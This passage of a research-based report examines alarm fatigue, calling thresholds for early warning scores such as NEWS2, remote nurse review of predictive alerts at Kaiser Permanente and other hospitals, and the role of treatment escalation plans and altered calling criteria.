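A larger study by Bonafide's group suggests that nurses can often tell which alarms matter. According to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), 38 nurses looked after 100 children during the recorded hours, and 11,745 alarms sounded, of which 50 were critical. Nurses reached those 50 in about a minute on average, while the median response to all alarms was 10.4 minutes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, nurses responded faster early in a shift, when they had only one patient, or when they had previously answered an alarm that needed intervention. Nurses with less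 than a year's experience were also quicker, perhaps because they had not yet learnt to ignore alarms or were less sure which ones they could leave.

In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), an observer followed nine nurses, who decided not to respond to 67% of the alarms they heard while outside the child's room. Their most common reason was that something about the situation reassured them, such as a medical team already being with the child. The nurses thought treatment was needed in only 14 (7%) of the 207 responses the observer recorded.

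More recent figures from Sweden also suggest that staff protect their response to serious alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, collected 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments. At the two busier ones, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. The response to high-severity alarms slowed by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour, while the response to low-severity alarms slowed by one second for about every five. Doubling the load at a busy department from 120 to 240 alarms an hour would thus be associated with an extra delay of about one second for serious alarms and 25 seconds for the others.

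In these studies, staff seem to slow down mostly for alarms they expect to be unimportant. This is sensible, but it delays their response when they misjudge one. The studies don't support the idea that staff stop noticing alarms altogether. However, confirming an alarm isn't the same as treating a patient, and a median reveals little about the rare alarm that nobody notices.

### Why a call is different from an alarm

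The findings on bedside alarms apply only loosely to calls. A monitor can sound hundreds of times a day, and a nurse can silence it in seconds or wait for it to stop. When a nurse calls a doctor, someone has already looked at the patient, and the doctor has to answer and often has to come. An unnecessary call therefore takes far more of a person's time than an unnecessary alarm, but calls are too rare to become background noise. The San Francisco beds produced about 500 times as many audible alarms per patient as Birmingham would have produced alerts at a threshold of 5.

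Electronic alerts like Duke's are somewhere between the two. Software produces them automatically, as a monitor does its alarms, but each one is a request for a particular person to review a patient. Duke's experience suggests that staff can come to disregard alerts even when there are far fewer of them than alarms.

Too many calls may also cause trouble even when doctors are not fatigued by them. A doctor who takes every call seriously can still reach a bleeding patient late because she is examining one who is well.

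### What a call costs, and what it may be worth

*Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* cites earlier work in which intensive care nurses spent 35% of their working time responding to alarms. Pankhurst and colleagues worry most about the patients whom responders leave to answer ward calls. At a threshold of 5, the day's first NEWS2 score misses more than half of events, so hospitals still depend on ward rounds and on staff who notice symptoms. Answering alerts often takes doctors away from that work.

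This argument is based on staff time, and Pankhurst and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone came to harm. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* quotes a similar warning from a 2019 review by Gerry and colleagues, that scores might have a "detrimental effect on patient care", but Scott and colleagues found no study of NEWS that reported harm. Studies that count deaths across a whole hospital include the patients whom responders leave, so they ought to have detected a large harm of this kind. Most of those studies were weak, though, and could easily have missed a small one.

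The case for accepting many calls is that the Birmingham method, like earlier accuracy studies, counts an alert as false even if treatment on the ward saves the patient. It would also count an alert as false if a doctor examined the woman who scored 6 two days after her operation, ordered a blood test and ruled out a bleed, even though she and her nurse would be better off knowing. Other visits lead to new limits on treatment, which may help the patient without being a rescue.

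So some of the other 51 of the 52 reviews are still useful. If one in ten of those 51 led to treatment that helped, about six of the 52 would have been worthwhile, or one in eight or nine. The one-in-ten share is only an assumption, and knowing the true share matters much more than adding another decimal place to a score's accuracy.

A rough estimate of staff time also favours a fairly low threshold. Suppose that each review takes an hour, and that one in ten of the patients whose events the score predicts does better because somebody came. A threshold of 5 would then take about 520 hours of reviews for each patient helped, or three and a half months of one clinician's work. Lowering the threshold from 7 to 5 would take about six months of work for each extra patient helped, which many health services would accept. Adding the single-sign rule would take more than two years for each extra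 patient helped, which is much harder to defend if the alert requires a doctor's visit.

These estimates allow for one review a day and treat all hours the same. When one doctor is covering several wards at three in the morning, the harm from an unnecessary review depends on who else is waiting. So a threshold that is reasonable at noon may be too low at night, even though patients are no safer then.

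### Reducing unnecessary alerts

Raising the threshold is the simplest remedy, but it misses more patients. A more accurate score can largely avoid that trade-off, as eCART did in the Yale comparison.

The obvious remedy for monitors is a delay, so that an alarm sounds only if the abnormal reading lasts. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms from newborns in a Kenyan hospital, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would presumably have silenced nearly all of those, but the study didn't test one. *Staggering Number of Hospital Monitors Leads to Alarm Fatigue* (2014), an interview about the San Francisco study, warns that researchers who had reduced alarms with delays hadn't measured what happened to the patients. A delay also makes the remaining alarms sound later, which matters more for some problems than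 for others.

Hospitals can also change the limits. The San Francisco hospital's own settings caused some of its alarms. The manufacturer had set the alarm for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that many patients have permanently, to show a silent message, but the hospital made it audible. It also lowered the upper limit for heart rate from 150 to 130. Drew and colleagues recommend sounding the atrial fibrillation alarm only when the rhythm starts or stops, and having monitors prompt staff to tailor limits to the patient. Doctors can similarly set a different calling threshold for a patient whose readings are always abnormal.

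Training seems to help less. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* tested a manual for intensive care nurses. The share of alarms for which a nurse checked the cause and either dealt with it or told a doctor rose from 38.9% to 46.9%.

With early warning scores, many of the excess alerts are repeats about the same patient. In Birmingham, a limit of one alert per patient per day would have cut alerts at a threshold of 5 by two-thirds, from 37.6 to 12.3 per 100 patients. A hospital can estimate the effect of such a limit from old records before it turns on any alerts. Capan, Hoover and colleagues used old records in this way to compare three sets of rules for triggering and muting alerts on three wards.

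Duke now uses such a pause. DIHI, the university's health innovation institute, says that NEWS gave frontline nurses alarm fatigue, and describes its replacement in an April 2026 update. Every 20 minutes, a machine-learning model recalculates the risk for each patient on the hospital's step-down units, which are for patients who need closer watching than on a general ward. If the risk is above the threshold, a page now goes to the charge nurse of a response team instead of the patient's own nurse. The software then sends nothing more about that patient for six hours. This limits the pages about a patient who stays above the threshold to four a day, when there could otherwise be 72.

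The pause was four hours when the system started in May 2025, and the response team's nurses helped lengthen it. The hospital also stopped alerts for patients receiving only comfort care. DIHI reports a current load of 8.7 pages a day. The 3,966 pages since the start average about 12 a day, so the load may have fallen after those changes, though the update doesn't include an explanation for the difference. Staff at Duke Regional, a smaller hospital in the group, plan to set the thresholds partly by how many patients the nurses have time to see.

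Duke has not published results for deaths or moves to intensive care, so we know only that the new system sends a manageable number of pages. Pausing the pages can also be dangerous. If a nurse sees a patient at 18:00 and finds little wrong, the software will send no more pages until midnight, even if its estimate of the risk doubles at 20:00. Until then, the patient depends on the ward's own observations. A safer version would end the pause early if the estimated risk rose well above the level that triggered the first page.

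## Should a remote nurse review alerts before the ward is called?

Nurses at Duke seem to have ignored alerts about their own patients, so the hospital now sends alerts to a response team. Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer, runs 21 hospitals in Northern California where a remote nurse reads the patient's record before anyone on the ward hears about an alert. Kaiser calls this programme the Advance Alert Monitor.

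### From the score to the bedside

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of the programme. Every hour, software estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or moving unexpectedly to intensive care within the next 12 hours. It uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and converts the sum into a probability. The inputs include vital signs, laboratory tests, long-term illnesses and time spent in hospital. The researchers fitted the model to 649,418 hospital stays between 2010 and 2013, so it is old by current standards.

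An estimated risk of 8% or more sets off an alert. At that threshold, the model has a sensitivity of 49% and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients. The staff then take these steps:

1. A remote nurse reads the patient's record and contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse.
2. The two nurses review the case together.
3. The rapid response nurse assesses the patient and contacts the patient's doctor.
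4. The doctor decides whether to change the treatment, move the patient to intensive care or ask for a palliative care consultation.
5. The remote nurse keeps checking the record to make sure that staff have followed the programme's rules.

The rapid response nurse has three hours to do her part and document it, according to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile by AHRQ, a US government health agency. The profile reports that the nurses' compliance is consistently over 90%. Three hours would be much too long for a patient with a NEWS2 of 7, who should be assessed within 30 minutes. But Kaiser's alert is a forecast for the next 12 hours, and ward staff still have to call for help themselves in an emergency.

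Kaiser began with a pilot at two hospitals in November 2013, without remote nurses. Doctors and nurses there could see the scores on their own screens, updated every six hours. For the other 19 hospitals, Kaiser hid the scores from ward staff to avoid alert fatigue and had remote nurses review the alerts instead. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) puts the workload at about 16,000 alerts a year, which is about two a day at each hospital and about one every half hour for the remote team.

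### The results at 19 hospitals

Kaiser introduced the programme at those 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues compared patients who reached the alert threshold after their hospital joined with patients who would have reached it before their hospital joined. They calculated the second group's scores from old records. Of 548,838 ward stays, 43,949 reached the threshold.

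| Outcome after reaching the threshold | Programme running (15,487 stays) | Programme not yet running (28,462 stays) | Adjusted relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) |
| Went to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% | 0.91 (0.84–0.98) |
| Alive, at home and not readmitted at 30 days | 66.3% | 62.5% | 1.04 (1.02–1.06) |

The researchers estimate that the programme avoided 3.0 deaths per 1,000 ward stays (interval 1.2 to 4.8), or about one in 330. Their figure of 520 deaths avoided a year is a projection, not a count. At 3.0 per 1,000, the 153,000 yearly stays they cite would give about 460 avoided deaths, and the programme was running for only about a third of the patients who reached the threshold.

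One life saved in 330 stays is more than ten times the benefit that MERIT's figures suggested for a well-run calling system. Part of the difference arises because Kaiser's figure includes deaths among patients with a do-not-resuscitate order and deaths after patients went home, while MERIT's count of unexpected deaths excludes both. Still, an effect this large would need a strong study design to be convincing.

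This study was not a randomised trial, because Escobar and colleagues had neither the technical means nor the organisation's approval to randomise individual patients. The three hospitals with the most expected deaths and transfers to intensive care started the programme first, in random order. The order of the other 16 depended on geography and on when the few teams who could set up the programme were free. The comparison group also included everyone who reached the threshold in the year before the first hospital joined, so its patients were treated at an earlier date on average. The researchers adjusted for the general trend over time, but this can't remove the effects of every other change that happened as the programme spread.

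Among patients who never reached the threshold, the risk of death hardly changed (relative risk 0.97, interval 0.93 to 1.02). This supports the result, because their risk should have fallen too if care had been improving for everyone. It also suggests that the response nurses weren't neglecting other patients to answer alerts.

The figures for individual hospitals are less reassuring. At the first four to join, 30-day mortality fell from about 23% to 17%. At the last six, which had the programme for only six to 15 weeks before the study ended, it fell from about 20% to 11%. A programme is unlikely to work better in its first weeks than after a year of practice. One possible reason for the larger fall is that the researchers counted missing or incomplete outcomes as favourable. Every hospital had the programme from mid-January 2019, so any late deaths missing from the records would have made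 its results look better. The first four hospitals supplied 60% of the programme's patients, so missing deaths probably can't explain the whole result, but the true reduction may be smaller than 16%.

It is also unclear what staff did differently. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant differences in treatments, in how often staff measured vital signs or in changes to resuscitation decisions. Patients in the programme were less likely to die without a referral to palliative care, but that doesn't explain why fewer died. The researchers accept that a broad change in the hospitals' culture could have reduced deaths.

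### Alerts that go straight to hospital staff

Two randomised trials at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis sent alerts from the same algorithm to different people. Researchers at Washington University had built the algorithm from records of 2007 to 2010. *A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reported the first trial, mentioned earlier, in which accurate alerts didn't improve outcomes. During 2011 the software paged the charge nurse, who was supposed to assess the patient and then ring the doctor or the response team. Among patients who set off an alert, 10.6% of those on the four wards that received the pages died, compared with 10.1% of those on four wards where the alerts stayed hidden.

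Bailey and colleagues suspected that the trial had failed because it relied on ward nurses to phone doctors. The second trial, *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014) by Kollef and colleagues, therefore sent the alerts to a response team nurse with no other duties, who had to respond within 20 minutes. A computer randomly assigned 571 patients to have their alerts sent or hidden. Death rates were again similar (7.3% when alerts were sent and 7.7% when they were hidden), as were rates of transfer to intensive care (17.8% and 18.2%). Patients whose alerts went to the nurse stayed in hospital for 8.4 days on average, a day less than the others.

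The trial by Kollef and colleagues was too small to contradict Kaiser's result. Its odds ratio for death was 0.95, with an interval from 0.51 to 1.76, so it is compatible with a much larger benefit than Kaiser's or with serious harm. But it does suggest why a direct alert might achieve little. The response nurse contacted the patient's doctor for 28.7% of the patients whose alerts she received and 19.6% of those whose alerts were hidden, so the alerts led to about nine extra conversations with a doctor per 100 patients. The alerts also came a median of 27 hours before a move to intensive care and more than eight days before a death, so a nurse who arrives within 20 minutes may find nothing to treat.

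At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, alerts went to either the patient's own team or the response team, depending on the patient's estimated risk. *Real-Time Machine Learning Alerts to Prevent Escalation of Care* (2024) compared patients on units with and without these alerts between July 2019 and March 2020, when COVID-19 ended the study early. The adjusted rate of escalation was 43% higher with the alerts, although the researchers had expected it to be lower. With the alerts, 7% of patients died in hospital or within 30 days, compared with 9.3% without them (adjusted relative risk 0.76, confidence interval 0.58 to 0.99).

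Those two results could fit together, since staff who act on an early warning may escalate more cases and lose fewer patients. But the researchers assigned the 2,740 patients by admitting unit, not at random. Before adjustment, escalation rates were almost the same in the two groups, at 12.3 and 11.3 per 1,000 patient days, so the 43% increase depends heavily on the adjustment. The mortality result is only just statistically significant. It is encouraging, but much weaker evidence than the hospital's news release suggests in saying such alerts "can substantially improve patient outcomes".

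Other hospitals send abnormal readings directly to a team that comes to the bedside. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) reports 173 deaths among 2,139 patients before a British hospital installed such a system and 147 among 2,263 afterwards. *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)* (Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues, 2022) reports that resuscitations at a Riyadh hospital fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 patient days after the change. Both are before-and-after studies, a weakness they share with most studies of NEWS.

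| Study | First person to receive the alert | Comparison | Deaths with the system | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Ward's charge nurse | Randomised wards | 10.6% | 10.1% |
| Kollef and colleagues | Response team nurse | Randomised patients | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Escobar and colleagues | Remote nurse | Hospitals joining at different times | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Mount Sinai | Ward team or response team | Different units, not randomised | 7% | 9.3% |
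| Subbe and colleagues | Response team | Before and after | 6.5% | 8.1% |

The randomised trials found no benefit, but the other three studies did. Research on response teams and on NEWS is divided in the same way. Remote review might explain why Kaiser did better than St Louis, but so could Kaiser's weaker study design or much larger number of patients. CONCERN is an exception, because its randomised trial found fewer deaths without a reviewer.

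### What does the remote nurse contribute?

Kaiser's response nurses would have few false alarms to deal with even if the remote nurse didn't filter them. Kaiser's system produces one alert a day for every 35 patients, or about three per 100. In Birmingham, a NEWS2 threshold of 7 would have produced four per 100, even with a limit of one per patient per day. Kaiser keeps the number low mainly by setting a high threshold, which means missing half of the patients who deteriorate. AHRQ says the remote nurse decides whether to contact the hospital, whereas Paulson and colleagues say she contacts the response nurse after each review. Neither source reports how many alerts she stops.

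Filtering would matter more with a sensitive system. *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System*, a study of continuous monitoring on ordinary wards, found that single alerts detected most patients who later needed intensive care but were worse at excluding those who didn't. Patients who deteriorated set off more alerts than those who didn't. A reviewer who can see all of a patient's alerts could use that difference, but a ward nurse who gets them one at a time might not.

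Following up on alerts seems a more important contribution. In St Louis, nobody had the job of checking that an alert led to a conversation with the doctor, and it often didn't. Kaiser's remote nurse checks the record afterwards, and the response nurse knows this. The gap between Kaiser's 90% compliance and PRONTO's 27% is so large that the follow-up has probably changed what staff do, although the two figures aren't directly comparable and a nurse can complete a note without improving the patient's care.

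The programme also brought extra staff. Each hospital that joined had a response nurse on duty at all hours with no assigned patients, which AHRQ says requires 4.2 full-time posts. Between alerts, these nurses visit other high-risk patients. They resemble the outreach team that reduced deaths without any algorithm in the English trial by Priestley and colleagues. Kaiser also standardised its treatment plans and made palliative care available every day. In Kaiser Permanente's *Behind the scenes alert system another set of eyes*, Escobar says the programme "is not just a sophisticated statistical model".

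Escobar and colleagues can't separate the effects of these parts, and neither can a comparison of Kaiser with St Louis. A hospital group could test the effect of remote review by giving every hospital the same response nurses and the same algorithm, then randomly choosing which alerts go through a remote nurse. A third group of alerts, for which the remote nurse only checks afterwards that someone has acted, would show whether having her read the record first helps.

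### Costs and an ageing model

If the 4.2 posts per hospital were all new, the 19 hospitals needed about 80 extra nurses, and the programme avoided almost six deaths a year per post, based on the estimate of 460 deaths avoided a year. Even if the true benefit were a tenth of that, it would avoid one death a year for roughly every two posts, which compares well with many treatments. This calculation leaves out the remote nurses, the software and the training. Escobar and colleagues warn that the arrangement may not be feasible for many hospitals, because Kaiser spreads the cost of its remote team over 21 hospitals.

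Little evidence on costs has been published, as *Economics of implementing an early deterioration detection solution for general care patients* notes. The British study *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* estimated that notifying a response team directly is cost-effective. That estimate depends on the system saving lives, and the evidence that direct notification does so is weak.

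A prediction model can also become less accurate as patients and treatments change, which is called drift. Kaiser's model was trained on patients from 2010 to 2013, and by the time of the study its hospitals were admitting fewer people, who were probably sicker. The number of alerts up to 2020 doesn't suggest drift, but drift is still possible because a model can produce the expected number of alerts for the wrong patients. At one alert a day per 35 patients, 153,000 stays a year of about three and a half days each would produce roughly 15,000 alerts, close to the 16,000 that Paulson and colleagues report. AHRQ advises hospitals to review their data regularly and refine the algorithm.

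Retraining a model that is already in use may teach it that worrying readings are harmless, because when an alert leads to treatment that saves a patient, the record shows someone who had those readings and recovered. *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a partial solution at Mount Sinai. Every day, intensive care doctors visit the 15 patients with the highest scores, and the hospital retrains its algorithm on the doctors' assessments instead of on what happened later. However, these visits provide no information about patients whom the algorithm wrongly scored as low risk.

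### Delay, missing context and dependence on one team

Each extra person who reviews an alert delays the response. A few minutes' delay matters little when the warning comes 12 hours ahead, but it could be fatal for a patient whose airway is closing. Remote review therefore suits forecasts of deterioration, and a hospital should let its staff call the response team directly about any emergency.

The remote nurse also knows only what is in the record. She can't see the changes in a patient's appearance that often worry ward nurses. If she can dismiss alerts but not add them, she is like a nurse who can only cancel calls. Suppose that 100 patients are going to deteriorate and the model flags 49. If she wrongly dismisses one in ten of the flagged patients, she will pass on 44. Reviewing each case with the response nurse, as Kaiser does, should catch some of these mistakes, but only if she contacts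 that nurse before deciding whether to dismiss the alert.

A central team is also a single point of failure, because 21 hospitals lose their alerts at once if its computers fail or too few nurses turn up for work. But according to the British cost analysis, automatic notification protects patients by adding a second route to help when bedside staff don't raise the alarm. Both can be true. If ward staff called in time for 30 of 100 deteriorating patients, and the remote route independently reached 44, at least one route would reach about 61.

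The real figure would be lower, because the two routes aren't independent. The model uses vital signs that ward nurses measure and enter, so if nobody counts a patient's breaths, both the ward and the remote nurse may miss the same problem. Ward staff might also call less often if they believe someone else is watching. Kaiser's decision to hide the scores may help, since nurses can't be reassured by a low score they don't see.

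## How do decisions made in advance change when to call?

Some patients who reach a calling threshold are already dying or don't want intensive care. Their doctors can agree a treatment escalation plan with them, which records the treatments they should and should not receive if they get worse. For patients whose readings are always abnormal, a doctor can instead reset the threshold. A mistake in a reset threshold can go unnoticed for longer than one in a plan, because the threshold affects whether anyone calls at all, while a plan mainly affects what staff do after a call.

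### What a plan records

A plan's main entry is usually the ceiling of care, the most intensive treatment that staff should give. On NHSGGC's *Treatment escalation plan*, a form from Glasgow, the doctor picks one of four levels: referral to intensive care with possible mechanical ventilation, high dependency care, treatment on the ward, or comfort care alone. Patients there who should have a plan include those with very severe frailty, advanced cancer or late-stage dementia, and anyone who asks for one. BSUH's *Treatment Escalation Plan* (2020), from Brighton, has separate yes-or-no questions about resuscitation, intensive care, high dependency care, mask ventilation for some lung patients, and calls to the emergency team.

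An order not to attempt resuscitation covers only what happens once a patient's heart or breathing has stopped. Calling rules apply before that point, so the order doesn't determine what a doctor should do for a patient with a score of 8. A patient with such an order can still go to intensive care, although Glasgow's form asks the doctor to discuss this with the intensive care team first. Some staff wrongly treat the order as a reason to withhold other treatments, which is one reason hospitals introduced fuller plans.

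A senior doctor usually approves the plan. Scotland's national guideline, in Right Decisions' *Planning and decision making*, recommends getting input from the patient and family and not focusing only on resuscitation. Doctors differ in where they set limits. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026), a review by specialists, reports that the grounds for limiting life-sustaining treatment vary with region, culture, religion and national wealth.

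The Brighton plan is not binding, and staff can reverse it if they think that is appropriate, such as in an emergency nobody foresaw, like choking on food. But a doctor is still not entitled to ventilate a patient who is awake, understands the decision and refuses.

### A frail patient with a score of 8

Suppose a very frail man of 87 is in hospital with pneumonia. He has agreed with his consultant to have antibiotics, oxygen and other treatment on the ward, but not resuscitation or a ventilator. At two in the morning he is breathing 26 times a minute (3 points), his oxygen saturation is 93% (2), he is on extra oxygen (2), and his pulse is 95 (1). His other readings score 0, so his NEWS2 is 8.

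His nurse still has to call, because the plan doesn't change the threshold. He may have a problem that ward staff can treat, such as fluid on the lungs or an infection that his antibiotic doesn't cover. The doctor who comes should look for causes like these, treat what she finds and relieve his breathlessness in the meantime.

Without a plan, she might have to decide in the middle of the night whether a man she has never met should go on a ventilator. The plan gives her a starting point, but she should check it with him, since he is alert and may have changed his mind. If treatment on the ward fails, she can concentrate on his comfort and ring his family.

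"Not for ventilation" is ambiguous. It could rule out only a tube in the windpipe, or also a tight-fitting mask that helps him breathe. "Ward care" also leaves it unclear whether the emergency team should come. If the ward doctor is busy elsewhere, the team may be the quickest way to get him the treatment he did agree to.

### How many calls concern people near the end of life?

*The Use of Altered Rapid Response Calling Criteria* (Crouch, Trahair and Aitken, 2020) cites research suggesting that up to a third of the patients whom rapid response teams review need end-of-life care. In *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts*, Flabouris, Nandal and colleagues (2015) followed 206 patients through their whole stay at a hospital in Adelaide. Of the 122 who had a call to a senior nurse, the ward's doctors or the emergency team, 46 (38%) also had a not-for-resuscitation order at some stage.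 Some of the orders may have come after the call, and a patient with an order isn't necessarily dying.

Better plans might prevent some of these calls, but telling doctors which patients are likely to die doesn't seem to be enough. *Impact of a prospective feedback loop aimed at reducing non-beneficial treatments* (2024) reports an Australian stepped-wedge trial that flagged older patients at risk of dying. The flags did not reduce admissions to intensive care or change the time to a patient's first emergency call.

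Treatment limits also complicate research on response teams. In *Unexpected versus all-cause mortality as the endpoint*, 65% of patients who died in hospital had some limit on their treatment at admission, and 85% had one by the time they died. A team has little chance of preventing these deaths, so the researchers counted only deaths of patients without a limit, and the team's benefit looked larger. But new treatment limits can lower this count without saving anyone, just as they can lower counts of cardiac arrests.

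### Do plans reduce harm?

The strongest claim for plans comes from *Impact of a treatment escalation/limitation plan on non-beneficial interventions and harms* (Lightbody, Campbell and colleagues, 2018), which reviewed the notes of 289 people who died after admission to a district hospital near Glasgow between February and May 2017. It counted any identifiable event as harm if it resulted from too much or too little treatment, or from treatment whose drawbacks significantly outweighed its potential benefits.

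| | Plan and no-resuscitation order | Order only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 155 | 113 | 21 |
| Average stay | 18.7 days | 12.5 days | 5.5 days |
| Died in intensive care or high dependency | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| Harms per 100 patients | 31 | 86 | 81 |
| Harms per 1,000 bed days | 17 | 69 | 148 |

Patients with only an order had 2.8 times as many harms as those who also had a plan. The gap in harms per day is wider because patients with plans stayed longer.

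The timing of the plans suggests that they didn't cause the whole difference. Among patients whose deaths were predictable, doctors completed the plan 11.3 days after admission on average, and the patient died about eight days later. If these patients had suffered harm at the order-only group's daily rate during the first 11 days, they would have had about 87 harms per 100 patients before the plans existed, but they had 33 over their whole stay. Either they were already at lower risk before the plan, or harm is concentrated in the last days of life.

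The reviewers also knew which patients had plans, and two of them had helped develop and introduce the form. An earlier study of a similar form, by Fritz and Fuld, found a 37% reduction in harm per patient day, compared with 77% in Scotland. Every patient in the Scottish study died, so it can't show whether a plan ever led doctors to withhold treatment that would have saved someone.

### ReSPECT

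Resuscitation Council UK launched the Recommended Summary Plan for Emergency Care and Treatment (ReSPECT) in 2016. It combines a patient's values and preferences with recommendations for an emergency. Fritz, Slowther and Perkins explain in *Resuscitation policy should focus on the patient, not the decision* (2017) that the plan's designers included the word "recommended" to make clear that it isn't legally binding. Nearly half of general practices in England now use it, according to *Experiences of using the Recommended Summary Plan for Emergency Care and Treatment* (2025).

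*Recommended summary plan for emergency care and treatment* (Perkins, Hawkes and colleagues, 2022) evaluated the use of this plan, known as ReSPECT, in hospitals. The study compared trends in cardiac arrest data from 189 hospitals between 2015 and 2019, before and after some of them adopted ReSPECT. Good planning should reduce the share of resuscitation attempts that staff abandon as futile.

| Resuscitation attempts abandoned as futile | January 2015 | December 2016 | December 2019 |
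|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that adopted ReSPECT | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Other hospitals | 11% | 6% | 4% |

Most of the fall came before hospitals adopted ReSPECT, and hospitals without it improved at least as much afterwards. Perkins and colleagues also found no evidence that ReSPECT affected survival or the number of cardiac arrests.

A plan should cover all emergency treatment, not only resuscitation, so the researchers also examined 3,439 patient records at six hospital trusts. On average, 20% of patients had a full form, but the share ranged from 6% to 41%. Of the forms, 92% recommended against resuscitation and 78% included some other specific recommendation. About a third covered ventilation through a tube and only 14% mentioned antibiotics, so the frail man's plan would have been unusually detailed.

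### A second oxygen scale

NEWS2 has a separate oxygen scale for people with hypercapnic respiratory failure, whose lungs don't clear enough carbon dioxide. Doctors usually aim to keep these patients' oxygen saturation at 88–92%, because too much oxygen can raise their carbon dioxide further. On the ordinary scale, a saturation of 90% scores 3 points at every check, even though it is within that target. On the separate scale it scores 0, while 97% on extra oxygen scores 3 because the patient may be getting too much.

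The Royal College of Physicians limits the second scale to patients in whom a blood gas test has confirmed the condition, during this admission or an earlier one. A competent decision maker must choose the scale and record the choice. In its 2020 guidance, the College acknowledged that staff often used the second scale for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease who had no history or evidence of the condition, and commonly didn't record the decision.

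This mistake can prevent an emergency call. Suppose a woman with lung disease but normal carbon dioxide has an oxygen saturation of 88% while breathing room air, and 4 points from her other signs. Her total on the ordinary scale is 7, which requires an emergency assessment. On the wrong scale her total is 4, and a ward nurse decides whether to call anyone.

Some patients with chronic respiratory failure score for low oxygen on either scale. The College recommends that a competent clinician set an individual threshold for these patients at the first assessment and reconsider it every day.

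### Altered calling criteria in Australia

Australian doctors can change a patient's calling criteria so that, for example, a breathing rate of 32 no longer requires a call to the emergency team. The table combines Crouch and colleagues' Brisbane results with other studies summarised in Monash Health Library's *Modifications to MET Call Criteria* (2024).

| Setting | Patients or admissions | Share with altered criteria | Result for those with altered criteria |
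|---|---|---|---|
| Brisbane hospital | 45,912 | 1.7% | 9.5% died in hospital, compared with 1.1% of all admissions |
| Melbourne emergency department | 14,159 | 5.1% | Higher adjusted risk of an emergency call, unplanned intensive care or death within 72 hours |
| Two Melbourne hospitals on one day | 430 | 6.0% | No worse safety outcomes |
| Toowoomba hospital | 4,009 | 6.8% | Similar rate of emergency calls |
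| Patients who had an emergency call at one hospital | 620 | 63.4% | More repeat calls and deaths |

Patients with altered criteria tend to be older and have more long-term illness, so more of them would probably die whatever their criteria. In Brisbane, 14.2% of them had an emergency call, compared with 9.0% of all admissions, but timing explains part of that gap. Among the patients with altered criteria who had a call, doctors had altered the criteria beforehand for only 27%. For nearly all the others, doctors altered them during or after the call, so the change can't have caused the call.

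The Toowoomba researchers concluded that altered criteria were detrimental to safety. Adverse events occurred in 93.3% of patients who met their altered criteria for a call and 3.8% of those who didn't. These figures could equally be reassuring, because the altered criteria separated the patients in trouble from the rest. To find out whether waiting for the altered limit harmed patients, researchers would have to compare similar patients with and without altered criteria.

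It is also unclear whether altering the criteria reduces the number of calls. In an audit in Launceston, Tasmania, patients whose criteria were changed around the time of an emergency call didn't have fewer repeat calls. But if these patients were sicker than the others, they might have had even more calls without the change.

In Adelaide, Flabouris and colleagues found that 416 patients had 559 readings over two separate days that would normally have required a call. Altered criteria exempted 220 of these readings (39%), including 23 of the 34 that would have brought the emergency team. The exemptions from emergency calls applied to only 11 patients, because one person with a constantly abnormal sign can produce many abnormal readings.

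Of the 29 Adelaide patients who died, 48% had altered criteria for emergency calls during their stay, compared with 10% of survivors. All but one of the 29 had a not-for-resuscitation order. This fits Crouch and colleagues' concern that doctors may be altering criteria instead of having a conversation about the end of life. A night nurse who sees only a new limit on the chart can't tell whether the patient is dying or has always had a slow pulse.

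### What goes wrong, and what might help

Vague plans are a common problem. *Using the Recommended Summary Plan for Emergency Care and Treatment* (Slowther, Harlock and colleagues, 2024) examined 141 ReSPECT forms from English general practices. Of the 122 forms with recommendations beyond resuscitation, 28 (23%) had only a general instruction such as "not for hospital admission". Care home staff and paramedics found some of the wording unhelpful in an emergency. Asking about each treatment separately helps, but staff also need to know what a treatment is for. Right Decisions' *Treatment escalation plans*, guidance from the Scottish Borders, gives the example of a patient dying of pneumonia, for whom antibiotics may be justified to give relatives time to arrive.

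Plans also go out of date. In a survey of 841 GPs by Slowther and colleagues, 89% agreed that a plan ensures clinicians know the patient's wishes, but 41% saw a serious risk that it would be out of date when needed. Scotland's guideline recommends regular review while a patient's condition is changing. In Brisbane, Crouch and colleagues found no record that anyone had reviewed the altered calling criteria. Hospitals could require an expiry time for each change, after which the normal limits return unless a doctor renews it.

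At night, staff may not be able to find the plan. GPs and care homes reported losing paper forms and having electronic copies that didn't match. The hospital in the Scottish study keeps plans at the front of the notes so that staff on nights and weekends can find them. Shared electronic records may work better across services. A dementia nurse interviewed for *Systemic Strategies to Prevent Nonbeneficial Treatments Near the End of Life* (2025) recalled at least two patients who had stayed at home because staff could see their plans, but one person's recollection is weak evidence of how often such records help.

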